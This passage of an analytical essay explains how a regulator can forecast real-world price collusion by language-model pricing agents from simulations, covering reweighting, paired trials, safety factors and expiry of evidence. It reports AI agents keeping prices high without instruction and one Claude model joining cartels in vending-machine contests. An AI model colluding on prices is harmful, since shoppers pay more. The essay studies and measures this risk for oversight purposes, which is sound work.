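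The regulator should therefore ask how many designs the researchers tried and whether they chose the reported one in advance. Ye and colleagues want stricter checks for more ambitious claims. A study that only suggests a hypothesis should show that its result doesn't depend on one prompt or one model, while a study that recommends a policy needs the most thorough audit. By that standard, a single pricing experiment with one prompt can justify examining a market more closely, but not making a rule for it.

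### Step 4: Reweight to real conditions

The 41% is the chance that the effect occurs in real markets. The regulator also needs to know how many markets it would affect, but the mix of market types in a simulation rarely matches the real mix.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain the correction with a medical trial. Researchers in Los Angeles measure a treatment's effect in each age group and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, they can keep the age-specific results and weight them by New York's ages:

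P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, and do(x) means that someone applies the treatment x instead of observing who takes it. P refers to the study, P* refers to the target population, and z is the feature that differs between them.

For pricing agents, x is letting language models set the prices, y is a high price, and z is the market composition. Lee supplies the first factor for markets with four sellers. The table counts a run as high-priced if the sellers' average Δ was at least 0.6 or their average price was more than 0.30 above the monopoly price. Suppose a survey found that real products had only four compositions, in the proportions shown.

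| Composition | High-priced runs in Lee's simulation | Share of real products (illustrative) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 17 of 20 (85%) | 50% | 42.5% |
| Gemini and Claude | 20 of 20 (100%) | 10% | 10% |
| Claude and GPT | 6 of 20 (30%) | 10% | 3% |
| All four models | 3 of 20 (15%) | 30% | 4.5% |
| Total | | 100% | 60% |

If the simulated effect occurs in real markets, it should therefore raise prices for about 60% of the products with four agents. Multiplying by the 41% chance that it occurs gives 0.41 × 0.60 = 0.25, the value of e in the second step. If only 10% of products had four Claude sellers and 70% had one seller of each model, the total would be 32% and the forecast would fall by almost half, even though the experiments were the same.

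The individual entries are also uncertain. A result of 3 in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 36%.

A larger problem is that Lee tested only 11 of the 35 compositions that four sellers choosing among four models can form. If each seller picked a model at random, three-quarters of markets would have an untested composition, such as three sellers running Claude and one running GPT. The regulator can't fill the gaps by averaging the results from single-model markets, because Lee's mixed markets often behaved quite differently from that average.

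Pearl and Bareinboim also show when the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, because they tend to correlate with age. If New Yorkers learn languages younger, the two cities may have the same ages and the result may need no correction, but the formula would apply one anyway. A regulator who relies on a vendor's name could be misled in the same way, because the name is only a proxy for the model and its instructions. Two sellers may both buy from Anthropic but run different models with different instructions.

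It also fails if the treatment changes the feature used for weighting. In Lee's two-model markets, DeepSeek firms earned more than their rivals. Sellers who noticed this might switch models, so the composition after a year of agent pricing would differ from the one in the survey. The regulator would then need the composition that results from agent pricing, which a survey taken at the start can't measure.

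Finally, the simulation and the real deployment must share some mechanism. If real shoppers' response to prices is completely different from the demand formula, results for a given composition will not carry over, and reweighting them will make the forecast look more rigorous without correcting the error.

### Step 5: Correct with paired trials

Comparisons of simulated and human customers have shown that simulated rates can differ greatly from real ones even after reweighting. The best remedy is to measure the difference, but researchers seldom do. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI agents that write programs for robots and other machines, and finds that studies rarely measure whether a program that passes in a simulator also works in the physical world.

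Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method for combining many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. For an average, it is

corrected rate = simulated rate in all runs − (simulated rate in the pairs − real rate in the pairs)

Suppose 1,000 simulated runs, matched to the real mix of products, give high prices 60% of the time. The regulator randomly picks 20 real products that agents price and rebuilds each one in the simulator. The simulator predicts high prices for 12 of them (60%), but only six (30%) have high prices in reality. Subtracting this overestimate from the rate in the 1,000 runs gives a corrected rate of 60% − (60% − 30%) = 30%.

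Here the corrected rate equals the real rate. If the simulator had predicted high prices for 14 of the 20, the regulator would have learned that its sample was more prone to high prices than most products, and the corrected rate would have been 60% − (70% − 30%) = 20%.

An approximate 95% interval for the corrected rate is

corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(σ²(difference)/n + σ²(simulated)/N)

where n is the number of pairs, N is the number of simulated runs, and each σ² is a variance. The variance of the difference depends on how often the simulator is right about individual products. The simulator can match reality in at most 14 of the 20 cases, because it predicts six more high prices than there are.

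| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated runs alone | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| 20 real products alone | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| Corrected, simulator right on 14 of 20 | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| Corrected, simulator right on 10 of 20 | 30% | 2% to 58% |

The simulation alone gives a precise answer that is wrong by half. The corrected estimate is right on average, but here it is no more precise than an estimate from the 20 real products alone, and less precise if the simulator is often wrong about individual products. Running a million simulations would hardly help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 20 pairs. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five points would take about 320 pairs, even with unlimited simulation.

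*PPI++* (2023) refines the method by giving simulated results less weight when they are less informative. If the simulator is right on 14 of the 20, the best weight is about one half and the interval shrinks to between 13% and 47%. The 20 pairs then give about as much precision as 28 real products would without a simulator. According to the paper, the refined method always improves on using real data alone.

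Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this promise holds only for large samples, because the weight has to be estimated from the few real cases. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between predicted and real results exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. With 20 pairs, the threshold is 0.24. The correlation is about 0.53 if the simulator is right on 14 of the 20 products and 0.09 if it is right on 10. Yes-or-no outcomes don't follow a bell curve, so the threshold is only a guide, but in the second case the regulator would probably do better to ignore the simulator.

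*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on robots, using a method called SureSim. A robot arm picked up 60 objects both in reality and in simulation, and the researchers added up to 700 more objects in simulation. When the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, the simulations narrowed the interval by 14%, which would otherwise have taken over 25% more physical trials. With another robot program and a correlation of 0.59, the saving in physical trials was about 20%. When the researchers left out one difficult starting position, the correlation fell to roughly zero and simulation gave no benefit.

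*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the same correction to surveys that language models answer in place of people. The correction is harder to apply to markets than to robots or surveys. A robot trial lasts minutes, while a single paired trial of a market could take months, and the regulator still needs comparable products to decide whether a real price is high.

In the running example, the paired trials largely replace the guess that combined 41% and 60%. Changing e from 25% to 30% raises the forecast to 180 products and £2.7 million. The uncertainty in e alone gives a range of 60 to 300 products, or £0.9 million to £4.5 million.

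The correction applies only to the population the regulator drew its pairs from. If the regulator had picked 20 products that shoppers complained about, the result would be weak evidence about the rest. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, show how to cover a wider range of settings. They defined a family of 883,320 strategic games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. Their language-model agents, which they had built before defining the games, gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as the same model did without special instructions. Because the games were a random sample, the researchers could extend this finding to the whole family.

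A regulator could list the kinds of market it cares about, varying the number of sellers, the vendors and the speed of repricing, then draw real markets from that list. Manning and Horton warn that no statistical procedure can guarantee accuracy in arbitrary new settings without a correct causal model.

### Step 6: Add a safety factor and an expiry date

The interval from the paired trials leaves out some ways of being wrong, such as a vendor changing its product next spring. Engineers handle this kind of uncertainty by building for a heavier load than they expect. A regulator can do the same with

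planning figure = forecast × k

and choose k from the record of similar forecasts. OpenAI's simulations of single chatbots predicted rates of misbehaviour that were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. With k = 3, the regulator would plan its monitoring for an overcharge of £8.1 million instead of £2.7 million.

The regulator should apply the factor in the opposite direction when overstating the harm would be the more serious mistake. Before accusing a retailer or banning a product, it might divide the estimate by three and ask whether a harm of £0.9 million would still justify the step.

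The regulator should apply the adjustment factor at the end, whether it raises or lowers the forecast. If five analysts each doubled the estimate for their own link to be safe, the total would be 32 times too high and nobody would see why. The regulator should also publish the unadjusted forecast, because that is the one to compare with the outcome.

Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that flaws at successive stages of an AI evaluation multiply. A test that loses 30% of its validity in the choice of tasks, 20% in the simulation and 25% in the scoring keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. Caban presents this as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and it is a good reason to distrust a long chain of approximations. But a regulator shouldn't multiply a simulated rate of 60% by 0.42 and forecast 25%, because a loss of validity can make the simulated rate too low as well as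 too high.

Studies disagree about whether simulated users make agents look more or less successful than they are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulated ones and found that the simulated users overstated agents' success. Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions.

A reassuring simulation result also needs a safety factor. If 1,000 runs produce no collusion, the true rate in that simulation could still be as high as 0.3%. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. No feasible number of runs, simulated or real, could show that pricing agents collude that rarely.

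Every forecast about an AI agent also goes out of date. In Andon Labs' vending machine contests, one Claude model joined cartels in every game, but its successor never joined one. The regulator could state that its forecast expires after six months or when a major vendor replaces its model, whichever comes first.

Old evidence still counts for something, since successive models share much of their training. One way to discount it is to raise the strength of the evidence to a power w between 0 and 1:

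new odds = prior odds × (P(result if real) / P(result if not real))^w

The simulation and the transfer test together multiplied the odds by 6.3, raising the estimate from 10% to 41%. If the evidence loses half its strength with each new generation of models, the estimate falls to 22% after one generation and 15% after two, and then keeps falling towards 10%. The one-half figure is a guess, and a regulator could improve it by checking how well results for past models predicted those for their successors.

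A proof of concept remains valid when new models are released. If agents have colluded without being told to, uninstructed collusion is possible, even if the next model does not collude.

Renewing the forecast means repeating the simulations and the transfer test with the new model. A new pricing model probably also needs new paired trials, even if the simulated market has not changed, because Badithela and colleagues note that the gap between simulation and reality depends partly on which robot program they test. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to real harm. A retailer that tried an agent on 20 products before using it on 2,000 would produce real data for the regulator's pairs.

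### Precaution or restraint

Few regulators will have paired trials when they first have to decide, so they need a default for how much weight to give a simulation.

The case for acting early is that field data arrive late. The first draft of the main study of German petrol stations appeared in 2020, about three years after pricing software became widely available there. By then shoppers had been paying more for some time, and a language model released in 2017 would have been obsolete. Conjeaud and colleagues cite the legal scholar Salil Mehra, who argued in 2016 for proactive regulation with established guidelines instead of reacting after harm occurs.

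Advocates of restraint reply that rules based on simulation artefacts will regulate the wrong things. Den Boer and colleagues, for example, advised agencies against treating pricing algorithms in general with suspicion. Taillandier and colleagues think that even exploratory simulations with language models are defensible only if the pattern still appears with new random seeds, reworded prompts and a different model. Simulations have also led to contradictory advice on how firms should time their price changes.

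What regulators target depends on how pricing programs reach high prices, which is disputed. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that simulated programs do so either by learning to retaliate or through statistical mistakes, and presents a proposal to permit only families of algorithms that provably reach the competitive outcome. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues have shown that even a no-regret seller can end up charging high prices against some rivals.

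*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that algorithms collude only if someone sets their parameters jointly, which would make it explicit collusion by the designers. If that is right, investigators should look for whoever coordinated the settings. The argument fits Q-learning programs, which usually stop colluding with unfamiliar partners. It fits Lee's language models less well, because models from different companies kept prices high even though nobody had tuned them to each other. Every seller received the same prompt, however.

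According to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), legislators in California and New York have proposed banning pricing algorithms completely, and a proposal in the US Congress would ban all communication channels between them. The paper recommends narrower rules that separate the information a program needs to set a sensible price from the information that predictably helps rivals coordinate.

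The two camps may disagree less about the forecast than it seems. Let p be the probability that the risk is real, L the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

Suppose both camps accept the 41% estimate from the third step. Someone who thinks a missed cartel does four times as much harm as a needless rule should act at any probability above 20%, so will act now. Someone who thinks a needless rule does twice as much harm as a missed cartel should wait until the probability passes 67%. More simulations won't settle their argument unless the results push the estimate below 20% or above 67%. They would do better to argue about how much harm each mistake does, for example how many price cuts a ban on repricing software would also prevent.

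Sometimes the two sides do disagree about the forecast. Den Boer and colleagues consider the simulated results mostly irrelevant to firms, which implies that researchers would see high prices in simulations almost as often if the risk were not real. Asking each side to write down its probabilities would show whether a dispute is about the forecast.

The threshold also depends on what the regulator proposes to do. Requiring vendors to keep records of their agents' prices and instructions might cost a fortieth of the harm it could help prevent. It would then be worthwhile at any probability above 2.4%, including the 8% that remains after the agents fail the transfer test. The records would make it easier to examine the code of pricing algorithms and test how they behave in use, as Harrington has proposed. They would also shorten the wait for field data, and that wait is the main reason for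 acting on simulations.
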